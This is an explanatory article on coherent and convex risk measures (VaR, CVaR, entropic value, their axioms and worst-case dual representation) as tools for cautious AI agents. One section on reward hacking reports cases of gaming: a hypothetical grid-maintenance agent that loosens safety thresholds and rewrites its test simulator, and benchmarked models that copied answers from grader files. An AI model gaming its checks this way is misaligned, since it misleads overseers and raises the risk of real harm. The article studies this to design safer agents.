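# Coherent and convex risk measures as a formal basis for cautious AI decision-making

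## What is a risk measure, and what caution is wanted from an AI agent?

A risk measure is a function that turns an uncertain payoff into a single number, with higher numbers meaning more risk. Banks and their regulators use risk measures to decide how much capital a bank should hold against possible losses. Since the late 1990s, mathematicians have studied two families of them, the coherent and the convex risk measures. A short list of axioms defines each family, and under mild technical conditions every member is equivalent to a worst case over a set of probability distributions. AI safety researchers want a similar-sounding kind of caution, in which an agent holds back when an action could end in disaster, or when it knows too little to tell whether it could. It is not obvious that the two kinds of caution are the same, or that mathematics developed for bank capital can provide the kind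 safety researchers want.

The standard model of a rational agent does not include this sort of caution. An agent is any system that takes in information and chooses actions, and its policy is its rule for choosing them. Each policy leads to an uncertain payoff X, a number that depends on how things turn out, where higher is better. The standard rule is to pick the policy with the highest expected payoff E[X], the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

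Suppose an agent must choose between two policies. Safe yields 10 for certain. Risky yields 20 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05. The expected payoff of Risky is 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 = 14, so an agent that maximises expected payoff chooses Risky. This is hard to fault if the same choice comes up a thousand times and the payoffs simply add up, because Risky then yields a total of about 14,000, with a standard deviation of about 830, against 10,000 for Safe.

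But if −100 stands for a crash that ends the run, there may be no later rounds in which to recover the loss. When losses have a long tail, the mean is a poor summary of what matters. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, says that expectations suit long-range operation, where ups and downs can average out, but not the many applications with a short horizon and serious risks. Nobody would accept a building that meets its safety constraint only on average. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car doesn't crash on average. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes the same criticism of AI testing, which mostly reports average performance.

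### Bad luck, unknown odds and a wrong objective

"Disaster" covers at least three different troubles, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

In the example as it stands, the agent knows both payoffs and both probabilities, so any loss is bad luck. If it takes Risky and loses 100, it made no mistake about the world, because it knowingly accepted a one-in-twenty chance of ruin. A designer might object to the payoffs and probabilities at which the agent accepts such gambles.

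The figure of 0.05 might come from forty trials of Risky, two of which failed. Forty trials cannot rule out a probability of disaster above one in twelve (about 8.3%), at which Risky's expected payoff drops below 10. Economists use the terms "ambiguity" and "Knightian uncertainty", after the economist Frank Knight, for uncertainty about which probabilities are correct. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, apply "Knightian uncertainty" to situations where probabilities are not available or do not make sense. An agent in an open-ended environment will often be in that position, with no trials of the action it is considering.

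The payoffs themselves can also be wrong. Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they give the agent a proxy objective, which may differ from the one they intend. Suppose the disaster in Risky also breaks the instrument that records the payoff, so that the record shows 20 whatever happens. The agent now treats Risky as a certain 20. It will take Risky however strongly it dislikes bad payoffs, because the recorded payoffs include no bad ones.

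Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines it as behaviour that maximises the proxy while degrading or bypassing the intended objective, and traces it to Goodhart's law, which says that an imperfect measure becomes unreliable when it is strongly optimised. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then rewrites the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. This increases its reward but also the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

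That case is hypothetical, but milder versions are easy to produce. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into small grid-based games with one reward that the agent sees and a hidden one that tracks what the designers intended. In a game with a hazardous shortcut, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden one. The gap widened when they trained smaller models directly on the visible reward. Their prompts did not state the goal of the games, which explains part of the failure. In a boat race, one model's hidden score rose from −9 to 22 once they told it to complete laps, though about 45 was attainable. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 realistic office and programming tasks that could be solved honestly. The models still used exploits, such as copying answers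 out of the grader's files, in 0% to 13.9% of runs, depending on the model.

Unlike the other threats, a wrong objective becomes more dangerous as the agent becomes more capable. A more capable agent estimates odds better and handles unfamiliar situations better, so ambiguity causes less trouble. But if its objective is a faulty proxy, it also gets better at finding actions that the proxy wrongly scores highly. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this in which simple or random behaviour is safe and the danger comes from competence. Their main theorem assumes that the designers' rewards for different outcomes are statistically independent, so that learning the reward for one outcome reveals nothing about the reward for another. They relax this strong assumption only partly, to independence between groups of similar outcomes.

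Some proposals address ignorance and misspecification together. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but whose initial beliefs allow for a large negative reward as well. After a long run of high rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It therefore avoids novel schemes, and it hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its own forecast drops below a threshold. Ebtekar and Cohen treat novelty as a sign of both dangers. The protection against a faulty objective covers only situations that the mentors themselves would avoid, so much of the safety comes from the mentors.

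### From bank capital to a cautious value

The theory of risk measures grew out of a practical question about banks. When a bank holds a position whose future worth is uncertain, such as a portfolio of loans, how much money must it set aside before a supervisor should accept the position? In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) examined the rules then used by exchanges and securities regulators, as well as quantile-based methods, and set out four properties that a sensible answer should have.

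On this reading, risk is an amount of capital. A supervisor decides which of a bank's positions are acceptable without added capital. The risk ρ(X) of a position X is the smallest sum m that makes X + m acceptable. If ρ(X) is negative, the bank could take money out and still satisfy the supervisor. Majumdar and Pavone apply this idea to robots by imagining a Robot Certification Agency that requires a deposit from the owner before a robot may operate, with larger deposits for riskier tasks.

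An agent can more conveniently make choices by maximising the cautious value V(X) = −ρ(X) than by minimising the risk ρ(X). For the measures below, V(X) is also the certain payoff that the agent would consider exactly as good as the gamble X.

Value at risk (VaR) is the simplest of them. The supervisor fixes a level α, perhaps 10%, and accepts any position whose probability of ending below zero is at most α. The cautious value is then a quantile of the payoff:

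q_α(X) = the largest c for which P(X < c) ≤ α, and VaR_α(X) = −q_α(X).

Risky falls below 20 in only 5% of cases, so its 10% quantile is 20 and its VaR is −20. A supervisor who used VaR to set capital requirements would therefore let the bank withdraw 20 from a position that has a one-in-twenty chance of losing 100. The same would be true if the loss were a million, because the quantile does not depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme example, restated here in payoffs instead of costs. One robot controller yields −1, −2 or −3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Another yields −1, −1.99 or minus ten billion with the same probabilities. At the 30% level the quantiles are −2 and −1.99, so a robot that minimizes VaR picks the second controller and accepts a 20% chance of an enormous loss for a gain of 0.01.

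Conditional value at risk (CVaR) repairs this by averaging over the bad cases. Other names for it are expected shortfall and average value at risk. Quoted as a payoff, the CVaR at level α is the mean payoff in the worst share α of cases:

CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q_u(X) du.

For Risky, the worst 10% of cases consist of the disaster, which has probability 0.05, and another 0.05 of probability from the good outcome. Their mean is (0.05 × (−100) + 0.05 × 20) / 0.10 = −40. Finance texts usually give the same quantity with the opposite sign, as a capital requirement of 40. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

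The entropic value has no cut-off between bad cases and the rest. It weights every outcome by an exponential that grows as the payoff falls:

V(X) = −(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θX)],

where the positive number θ sets how risk-averse the agent is. As θ shrinks towards zero the entropic value approaches the expected payoff, and as θ grows it approaches the worst possible payoff. At θ = 0.05 the expectation for Risky is 0.95 × e⁻¹ + 0.05 × e⁵, or about 0.35 + 7.42 = 7.77. The disaster has one twentieth of the probability and contributes more than nine tenths of the sum. The logarithm of 7.77 is about 2.05, which gives an entropic value of about −41.

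| What the agent maximises | Safe | Risky | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 10 | 14 | Risky |
| 10% quantile (VaR with its sign reversed) | 10 | 20 | Risky |
| 10% CVaR | 10 | −40 | Safe |
| Entropic value, θ = 0.05 | 10 | about −41 | Safe |

Here the quantile is the least cautious of the four, although banks long used it as their standard measure of risk. The choices also depend on the settings. For α of 5% or more, the CVaR of Risky is 20 − 6/α, so the preference switches at α = 60%, and an agent that looks at the worst 70% of cases prefers Risky again. With the entropic value, the switch comes at a θ of about 0.0085. The formulas determine the form of caution, but someone still has to decide how cautious the agent should be.

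### What a cautious agent would have to do

All of these calculations take the agent's payoffs and probabilities as given. Many safety proposals start instead from a base policy, which is a reference distribution over actions that people trust to be reasonably safe, such as the way human operators already behave. The agent may improve on the base policy but must not stray too far from it.

A common measure of distance from the base policy is the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an action or outcome is under one distribution than under another. If human operators would run some irreversible command in one session out of ten thousand, and the agent runs it in one out of a hundred, the density ratio for that command is 100. Density ratios apply to risk measures too. The 10% CVaR of Risky is its ordinary average under altered odds that raise the probability of disaster from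 0.05 to 0.5, a density ratio of 10.

Marklund and colleagues prove a modest result in favour of staying close to a base. However tight the limit on how much information a proxy can carry about what the designers want, some proxy within that limit, combined with a penalty of the right strength for departing from the base, does better on average than the base alone. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It holds under a mild condition, and they prove only that such a combination exists, not how to find it. Their base is the best an agent could do while knowing nothing about its environment or the designers' wishes, which is a much lower standard than a skilled human.

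Taken together, the threats and the examples suggest five requirements for any rule of cautious choice.

1. Avoid rare disasters. When the odds are known, the agent turns down a small gain that comes with a small chance of ruin, and its choice responds to how bad the ruin would be as well as to how likely it is.
2. Discount poorly understood options. Of two actions with the same estimated payoff, the agent prefers the one with more evidence behind the estimate.
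3. Withstand errors in the objective. A fault in the proxy may cost something, but it should not cost everything, even when the agent is very good at optimising.
4. Remain useful. An agent that attends only to the worst possible outcome meets the demand for safety by doing nothing: as Majumdar and Pavone remark, a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. Rockafellar makes the same point about engineering, where a demand that a structure withstand every conceivable storm or earthquake may leave no design to choose from.
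5. Stay consistent over time. If the agent is certain to prefer one plan to another tomorrow, whatever it learns in the meantime, it should already prefer that plan today. An agent without this property can reject a plan as too dangerous although it would find the same plan acceptable at the next step in every possible case.

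## What do the axioms require, and do they suit an agent?

Mathematicians who study risk measures first set conditions that any sensible cautious value should meet, then look for formulas that meet them. In the five most important conditions, X and Y are payoffs and m is a constant.

- Monotonicity: if X ≥ Y in every outcome, then V(X) ≥ V(Y).
- Cash additivity: V(X + m) = V(X) + m.
- Subadditivity: V(X + Y) ≥ V(X) + V(Y).
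- Positive homogeneity: V(λX) = λV(X) for every λ ≥ 0.
- Convexity: V(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≥ λV(X) + (1 − λ)V(Y) for every λ between 0 and 1.

The conditions are named for the risk ρ = −V, so the inequalities for subadditivity and convexity look reversed. A coherent risk measure satisfies the first four conditions, while a convex one needs only monotonicity, cash additivity and convexity. Given monotonicity and cash additivity, any two of the other three conditions imply the third, as Föllmer and Weber note, so every coherent measure is also convex.

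These conditions come from finance, where X is an amount of money. Majumdar and Pavone argue that a robot's valuations should satisfy all of them, plus two more. The first is law invariance, which requires payoffs with the same probability distribution to have the same value. The second is comonotone additivity, which requires V(X + Y) to equal V(X) + V(Y) when two payoffs always rise and fall together, because neither can then offset the other. The measures that satisfy all of these conditions are exactly the weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels, which include the expected payoff, the worst possible payoff and CVaR itself.

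Their argument explicitly assumes that a robot's costs are in money, such as fuel, repairs and damages. Most agents in AI research instead maximise reward, a score that nobody can spend or deposit. Researchers still apply the axioms to these agents. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), for example, uses the axioms for agents that act over many steps in an environment whose probabilities they do not know. Whether the financial reasons for an axiom also hold for agents that maximise reward depends on the axiom.

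### Monotonicity and cash additivity

Under monotonicity, a position that never pays less than another cannot need more capital. The mean-variance rule, one of the most popular risk measures in robotics, violates this axiom. It scores a payoff X by E[X] − β Var[X], and the variance term penalises an unusually good outcome just as it penalises a bad one. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, one controller yields −1, −2, −3 or −4 with equal probability, and another yields −2, −2, −3 or −4 in the same four situations. With β = 1 the scores are −3.75 and −3.44, so the robot picks the second controller, even though it is never better and sometimes worse.

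Rockafellar finds the same flaw in a traditional engineering safety margin, the mean minus some multiple of the standard deviation. An agent maximising the mean minus one standard deviation would turn down a free lottery ticket that pays 100 with probability 1%, because the ticket has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 9.95. The agent would also have a reason to throw away payoff in good outcomes to make its results more even.

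Monotonicity therefore suits reward as well as it suits money, provided that the reward measures what the designer wants. If the reward is a faulty proxy, a designer might take an extremely high score as a sign of tampering and want the agent's valuation to drop, but a monotone V cannot drop in response to a higher score.

Cash additivity depends more heavily on the payoff being money. If a bank adds m in cash to a position, the capital it still needs falls by m. He, Kou and Peng (2022), in *Risk Measures*, accept this only where the measure has a physical meaning, as it does for a clearing house that computes how much more a member must deposit. Reward involves no such deposit, so for an agent the axiom only requires that adding the same constant to every option leaves their ranking unchanged. This is convenient because the zero point of a reward scale is usually arbitrary, but it also means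 that the agent's appetite for risk does not depend on what it has already secured. A robot can risk ten points of charge on a short cut when its battery is nearly full, but not when it has only eight points left. If the payoff is the remaining charge, a cash-additive V ranks the options identically in both cases.

Mean-variance satisfies this axiom, since adding a constant leaves the variance unchanged, although Majumdar and Pavone's table lists it as satisfying only law invariance. The objection to mean-variance is that it violates monotonicity.

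### Subadditivity and separate checks

Artzner and colleagues justified subadditivity on the grounds that a merger should not create extra risk, so two banks that merge should need no more capital than they did separately. Majumdar and Pavone make a similar argument for robots. The deposit for running two robots together should not exceed the sum of their separate deposits, because one robot may make up for the other's failure.

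VaR breaks this rule. Suppose two independent bets each lose 100 with probability 4% and otherwise pay 0. At the 5% level the quantile of each bet is 0, so each looks free of risk. An agent that holds both loses at least 100 with probability 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%. That exceeds 5%, so the quantile of the pair is −100. The 5% CVaR is −80 for each bet and about −103 for the pair, well above the minimum of −160 that subadditivity allows. Föllmer and Weber show that VaR fails in this way whenever two loss events each have a probability within the chosen level but the chance that at least one happens exceeds it.

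For an AI agent, the danger comes from splitting up work. Suppose a system assigns twenty independent subtasks and approves each one whose chance of a serious loss is below 5%. If each has a 4% chance, all of them pass, but the probability that at least one causes a serious loss is about 56%. Under a subadditive measure, separate checks bound the risk of the whole, because V of the total is at least the sum of the separate values. A developer can then give each subtask a share of an overall risk budget. This argument requires payoffs that can be added together, but they need not be money.

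Majumdar and Pavone therefore reject VaR and, with it, chance constraints on costs, which many robot planners use. Such a constraint caps the probability that a cost exceeds some threshold, which is equivalent to limiting VaR. They still accept chance constraints for yes-or-no events such as a collision, where there is no size of loss to overlook.

Majumdar and Pavone are less sure about low-level control, and leave open whether to drop subadditivity and comonotone additivity for such tasks. A humanoid robot might minimise the sum of two costs, one for tilting its torso and one for looking away from a target. It cannot do one without the other, so the sum of the two separate risks does not describe anything the robot could do. The same doubt applies to reward functions that combine several terms for one movement.

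Even where the parts can stand alone, the guarantee may be too loose to help. He and colleagues describe a trader who buys the right to purchase a share at $100 and sells someone else the right to purchase it at $95. The combined position cannot lose more than $5, but the separate margin requirements add up to about $20. There is no reason to use the sum when the combination can be assessed directly.

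### Does the size of the stakes matter?

Positive homogeneity requires V to double when every payoff doubles. The usual defence is that the choice of units shouldn't matter. Majumdar and Pavone say that scaling all costs by a factor merely changes the currency, and Rockafellar considers it an advantage of coherent measures that rescaling doesn't affect an optimisation problem. This should appeal to designers of agents, since reward has no natural unit.

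But changing the units differs from changing the stakes. A designer who re-expresses rewards in hundredths of the original unit can keep every ranking the same by dividing the entropic value's θ by 100. If the stakes themselves grow a hundredfold, θ stays the same and the agent's choices may change, whereas with a homogeneous V they cannot. The table shows this for Safe and for Risky, which has a one-in-twenty chance of losing 100.

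| Payoffs multiplied by | Safe | Risky, 10% CVaR | Risky, 70% CVaR | Risky, entropic (θ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.114 | 0.138 |
| 1 | 10 | −40 | 11.4 | about −41 |
| 100 | 1,000 | −4,000 | 1,143 | about −9,940 |

An agent that uses the 10% CVaR refuses Risky even when the worst possible loss is a single unit. One that uses the 70% CVaR accepts Risky at every size, even if the possible loss is a hundred million. The entropic agent accepts Risky until the payoffs exceed about 17% of their full size, and refuses it beyond that.

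Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, introduced convex risk measures because the risk of a position may grow faster than its size, for example when a very large holding is hard to sell. Föllmer and Weber also call it questionable that, under a coherent measure, an acceptable position remains acceptable however much it is scaled up. *Liquidity, Risk Measures, and Concentration of Measure* studies how ρ(λX) changes as the stake λ grows. The curve is a straight line for a coherent measure, but for some important convex measures its shape depends closely on how likely X is to take extreme values.

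Homogeneity also weakens risk limits. *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage* (2022) concerns markets in which traders can pursue ever higher returns by enlarging a position without reaching their risk limit. A regulator who uses a homogeneous measure cannot rule this out in advance unless the measure is as conservative as a worst-case measure. Armstrong (2019), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, notes that VaR limits are even weaker than CVaR limits, whereas reasonable limits on expected utility are effective in any market that offers no riskless profit.

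Agents face something like liquidity risk too. A faulty update to one server takes an engineer an hour to fix, but the same update to every server at once may leave no working machine from which to repair the rest. In finance the market fixes the payoff, so the risk measure has to account for the extra risk of large positions. An agent's designer, however, writes the payoff and could assign total failure a far larger loss than the individual server failures added together. A convex measure is most useful when the designer has not foreseen which losses grow disproportionately with scale.

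The entropic value has two drawbacks. It depends on the unit of reward, so a setting such as θ = 0.05 means nothing until somebody decides what one unit is worth. It also isn't subadditive, because holding the same gamble twice is more than twice as bad. Majumdar and Pavone's axioms exclude it for both reasons, although it is popular in control theory. For independent payoffs, though, the entropic values add up exactly, so a risk budget still works for independent subtasks.

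### Hedging and randomising

Convexity requires that diversification not increase risk. An investor can divide money between two assets, so λX + (1 − λ)Y is a portfolio they could hold. An agent often cannot combine two actions this way, and it is easy to mistake a random choice between them for a mixture.

Suppose one bet pays 10 if a coin lands heads, another pays 10 if the same coin lands tails, and each pays 0 otherwise. Holding half of each bet pays 5 for certain. If the agent instead tosses a private coin to choose one of the bets, it receives 0 or 10 with equal probability, as it would from either bet alone. The 10% CVaR is 5 for the half-and-half portfolio and 0 for the random pick. The corresponding entropic values at θ = 0.05 are 5 and about 4.4.

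Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, call the portfolio an outcome mixture and the random pick a probabilistic mixture. Convexity applies only to outcome mixtures. A stochastic policy, which draws its action from a probability distribution, produces a probabilistic mixture, so convexity gives no reason to prefer it. An agent can hedge by splitting a computing budget between two methods or by sending robots along two routes. When it must choose one irreversible action, it may have no way to hedge.

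Randomising can still lower risk under some measures, but not under the entropic measure, for which *RASR* (2022) proves that a deterministic policy does as well as a randomised one. *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (2012) proves a similar result for CVaR applied step by step, but notes that a randomised policy may be strictly better for other risk-averse agents.

*Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes through a Distributional Lens* (2022) gives an example, restated here in payoffs. The agent's value is the lower of 0.8E[X] + 0.2CVaR₁₀%(X) and CVaR₅₀%(X), which is a coherent measure. One gamble loses 5 with probability 10%, and another loses 1.4 with probability 50%. Both have a value of −1.4, but a private coin toss between them has a value of −1.2. The rare large loss scores badly on the first quantity because of its CVaR₁₀% term, and the frequent small loss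 scores badly on the second, while the coin toss falls between them on both.

Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, identify when a random decision can beat every deterministic one. If the odds are known, deterministic decisions are optimal when the risk measure and the set of available decisions are both convex, because the agent can hedge instead of randomising. With known odds, they are also optimal when the measure never rates a random pick between two options above the better one. But when the odds are ambiguous, Delage and colleagues can construct a problem where randomising is strictly better for any ambiguity-averse measure that meets a mild continuity condition.

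An agent can raise its worst-case expected payoff by tossing a private coin. For example, suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportion, and the agent wins 10 if it correctly names the colour of the next ball drawn. Naming either colour outright has a worst-case expected payoff of 0, since the urn might contain no balls of that colour. If the agent chooses the colour by tossing a fair coin, its chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains, so its expected payoff is 5. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) reports that the best policies under VaR may all be randomised when an environment's parameters are uncertain. It still recommends deterministic policies for humanitarian work, where deciding at random may raise ethical concerns.

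### The case against subadditivity

Subadditivity remains controversial even for banks. The fullest case against it comes from He and colleagues, who begin by arguing that the examples in which VaR violates it tend to depend on the chosen level. At the 1% level, each of the two bets above has a quantile of −100, and so does the pair, so subadditivity holds. They also cite theorems showing that, for wide classes of risks, VaR is subadditive far enough into the tail unless the tails are so heavy that the expected loss is infinite. With tails that heavy, spreading money across many risks can increase the danger, so they see no real conflict between VaR and sensible diversification.

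That defence of VaR is fair for ordinary portfolios but weaker for an agent that optimises against the rule, because such an agent will search for the unusual cases. If the level is 1%, actions with a 0.9% chance of disaster become attractive. Föllmer and Weber's construction works at any level.

The other economic argument from He and colleagues is that mergers do create risk. They write that if Barings Bank had put its Singapore office into a separate company, the office's failure in 1995 would not have sunk the whole bank. The point is sound, and engineers isolate software components for the same reason, but it does not refute subadditivity, which compares V(X + Y) with V(X) + V(Y) for the same two payoffs. Removing the separation changes the payoffs, because a loss in one part can now spread to the other.

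The statistical objections are harder to answer. A measure is robust if a small change in the data causes only a small change in the estimate. One extreme observation can move an estimated CVaR arbitrarily far, but it barely moves a quantile. He and colleagues think that regulators need robustness so that different banks reach similar answers, and they note that it is hard to distinguish a moderately heavy tail from a very heavy one even with 5,000 daily observations, about twenty years of trading. They recommend median shortfall, which replaces the mean of the worst share α of cases with their median. At α = 10%, this is the 5% quantile. For Risky it is 20, so an agent using it would take the gamble.

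Föllmer and Weber reply that convex measures are meant to be sensitive to the tail. They describe an index of robustness from 0 to 1, developed by other researchers, on which CVaR scores 1. A measure that stays stable by hardly reacting to a recorded disaster is poorly suited to an agent whose first duty is to avoid rare disasters.

CVaR also has a weakness, as He and colleagues point out. The 10% CVaR is risk-neutral within the worst 10% of cases, so it is −10 for both a 1% chance of losing 100 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million. The entropic value at θ = 0.05 is about −18 for the smaller loss and about −999,700 for the larger one, which most people would consider an overreaction.

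The remaining objection concerns elicitability. A measure is elicitable if some scoring rule gives the correct forecast the best expected score, so that people can compare forecasts of the measure against data. Squared error does this for the mean, and a similar rule works for quantiles, but no rule works for CVaR. Suppose one payoff is always 0, and another is −1 with probability 25% and 1 with probability 75%. Both have a 50% CVaR of 0, so a valid rule would give a forecast of 0 the best expected score for each. If a coin toss decides which payoff applies, the expected score of any forecast is the average of its expected scores for the two payoffs. A forecast of 0 would therefore still score best, even though the 50% CVaR of the mixture is −0.25.

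This matters for machine learning, where a system usually learns a quantity by minimising an average error. A partial remedy is a formula that Rockafellar presents, which reads in payoffs

CVaR_α(X) = max over c of { c − (1/α) E[max(c − X, 0)] }.

An agent can choose its policy and the number c together to maximise an ordinary average over samples. Föllmer and Weber also mention researchers who dispute that checking forecasts against data requires elicitability.

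Expectiles are the only coherent, law-invariant measures that are elicitable. An expectile is the number e at which the expected excess above e equals a fixed multiple, at least 1, of the expected shortfall below e. With a multiple of 9, the expectile of Risky is about −18.6. The entropic value is also elicitable, because it is a transformation of an ordinary mean, but it is not coherent. Föllmer and Weber conclude that no law-invariant measure has every desirable property.

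### Choosing among the measures that remain

Blier-Wong and colleagues, writing in November 2026, approach the choice from a different set of axioms. They study optimized certainty equivalents, which in payoffs have the form

V(X) = sup over m of { m + E[u(X − m)] },

where u is concave, u(0) = 0 and u(x) ≤ x. One reading is that the agent takes a sure amount m now and values the uncertain remainder X − m with the function u. Setting u(x) = min(x, 0)/α gives CVaR, and u(x) = (1 − exp(−θx))/θ gives the entropic value. With u(x) = x − κx², the result is the mean minus κ times the variance.

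A new axiom, Fair-Coin Compensation, concerns two institutions that must take on two losses, one each, and toss a fair coin to decide who gets which. The toss exposes both to the chance of drawing the worse loss. They may agree beforehand that whoever draws the lighter loss will compensate the other. The axiom requires that the best such payment remove all the extra risk from the toss. Only optimized certainty equivalents satisfy this axiom along with two standard ones: that a more spread-out payoff with the same mean is never better, and that a guaranteed payoff is worth its amount.

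Neither VaR nor an equal average of the 50% and 25% CVaRs satisfies Fair-Coin Compensation, although the average satisfies all of Majumdar and Pavone's axioms. In one example, a sixth of a unit of extra risk remains whatever the two sides pay each other. The measures that satisfy both sets of axioms are the weighted averages of the expected payoff and a single CVaR. It is unclear why an agent should have to satisfy Fair-Coin Compensation, because the axiom assumes parties who can pay one another. That assumption makes sense for banks under a common regulator but not for agents that collect reward.

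Blier-Wong and colleagues consider Fair-Coin Independence, which requires that the ranking of X and Y stay the same if a fair coin determines whether each is replaced with the same third payoff Z. Among monotone optimized certainty equivalents, only the entropic values and the plain expectation satisfy this condition, while only mixtures of expectation and CVaR satisfy positive homogeneity. The expectation is therefore the only measure in the class that satisfies both.

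As before, the agent uses the 70% CVaR and prefers Risky to Safe. Now suppose a fair coin toss will first decide whether the project goes ahead or ends at once with a loss of 1,000. If the agent must choose a plan before the toss, it prefers Safe, at about −711 against −713 for Risky. If the project then goes ahead, the agent faces its original choice and switches to Risky.

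## How do the axioms lead to a worst case over distributions?

Every cautious value that satisfies the coherence axioms equals the worst expected payoff over some set of probability distributions, even though the axioms compare payoffs without referring to probabilities. Artzner and colleagues proved this for finitely many outcomes in the article that introduced the axioms, and the proof needs only one fact from geometry.

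Suppose that exactly one of n outcomes will occur. A payoff X is then a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ, a distribution Q is a list of probabilities q₁, …, qₙ, and the expected payoff under Q is E_Q[X] = q₁x₁ + … + qₙxₙ. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, state the theorem for costs. In payoffs, V is coherent if and only if

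V(X) = min over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[X]

for some non-empty set 𝒬 of distributions that is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members). The formula is the dual representation of V, and 𝒬 is the risk envelope. For a convex risk measure the corresponding formula is

V(X) = min over all Q of { E_Q[X] + a(Q) },

where the penalty a(Q) is a number, possibly infinite, attached to each distribution. If V(0) = 0, the smallest penalty is zero.

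The worst case can be pictured as the choice of an adversary who sees the payoff and then picks the distribution that hurts the agent most. A coherent measure lets the adversary choose only from 𝒬, without penalty, while a convex measure allows any distribution Q but adds a(Q) to the agent's expected payoff.

### From acceptable payoffs to probabilities

One half of the theorem, that a worst-case expectation over a set of distributions satisfies the four axioms, is easy to prove. For a fixed Q, the expectation E_Q satisfies all four, and taking the minimum over a set of Qs preserves them. Only subadditivity is not immediate. It holds because V(X + Y) uses a single Q for both payoffs, whereas V(X) + V(Y) can use a different minimizing Q for each, so V(X) + V(Y) can't be higher than V(X + Y).

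The other half constructs the set 𝒬 from a coherent V. A payoff X is acceptable if V(X) ≥ 0, and A is the set of acceptable payoffs.

1. A is a convex cone. By positive homogeneity, any multiple λX of an acceptable payoff is acceptable for λ ≥ 0, and by subadditivity so is the sum of two acceptable payoffs. If each payoff is a point in n-dimensional space, A is a wedge with its tip at zero.
2. Monotonicity puts every payoff that never falls below zero inside the wedge. Together with cash additivity, it also keeps out any payoff that is negative in every outcome. The same two axioms ensure that changing each outcome by at most ε changes V by at most ε, so A includes its boundary.
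3. Take any payoff Y outside A. The separating hyperplane theorem provides a flat surface with Y on one side and all of A on the other. In numbers, there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, not all zero, for which the sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ is at least 0 for every acceptable X and negative for Y. The dividing value can be zero because A is a cone. If the sum were negative for some acceptable X, a large enough multiple of X would cross any surface.
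4. The payoff of 1 in outcome i and 0 elsewhere is acceptable, and its weighted sum is wᵢ, so no weight is negative. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities. There is therefore a distribution Q under which every acceptable payoff has an expectation of at least 0 and Y has a negative one.
5. Let 𝒬 contain every distribution under which all acceptable payoffs have an expectation of at least 0. By cash additivity, X − V(X) has a value of exactly 0, so it is acceptable, and E_Q[X] ≥ V(X) for every Q in 𝒬. For any number m above V(X), the payoff X − m is unacceptable, so step 4 supplies a Q in 𝒬 with E_Q[X] < m. The lowest expected payoff over 𝒬 is therefore V(X). Since 𝒬 is closed and bounded, some Q attains it.

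The running example has only two outcomes, so a payoff can be written as (g, b), where g is the payoff in the ordinary outcome, with probability 0.95, and b is the payoff in the disaster, with probability 0.05. Under the 10% CVaR, a payoff is acceptable when g ≥ 0 and g + b ≥ 0. Each condition sets one edge of the wedge, and its weights, scaled to sum to 1, give a distribution. The first condition gives (1, 0), where disaster never happens, and the second gives (½, ½), where disaster has probability ½. The envelope consists of these two distributions and everything between them. Risky is (20, −100), which violates the second condition. Adding 40 to both outcomes gives (60, −60), which lies on the second edge, so V = −40.

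The two extreme distributions alone would produce the same V. Rockafellar (2018) points out in *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis* that any non-empty set of distributions, even a finite one, defines a coherent measure, and that different sets can define the same measure. Their closed convex envelope is the unique largest set that defines it.

With infinitely many outcomes, the axioms are no longer enough, and V must also satisfy a mild continuity condition called the Fatou property.

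### What breaks when an axiom fails

*Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2022) matches the axioms to properties of the weights. Monotonicity makes the weights non-negative, and cash additivity makes them sum to 1.

The mean minus one standard deviation violates only monotonicity. It is still a worst case over weighted sums, but some of the weights can be negative, as Rockafellar notes in the earlier tutorial on coherent risk. The free lottery ticket that pays 100 with probability 1% is valued at −8.95, which corresponds to weights of about −0.09 for winning and 1.09 for losing, so an agent that turns down the ticket is in effect giving the prize a negative probability.

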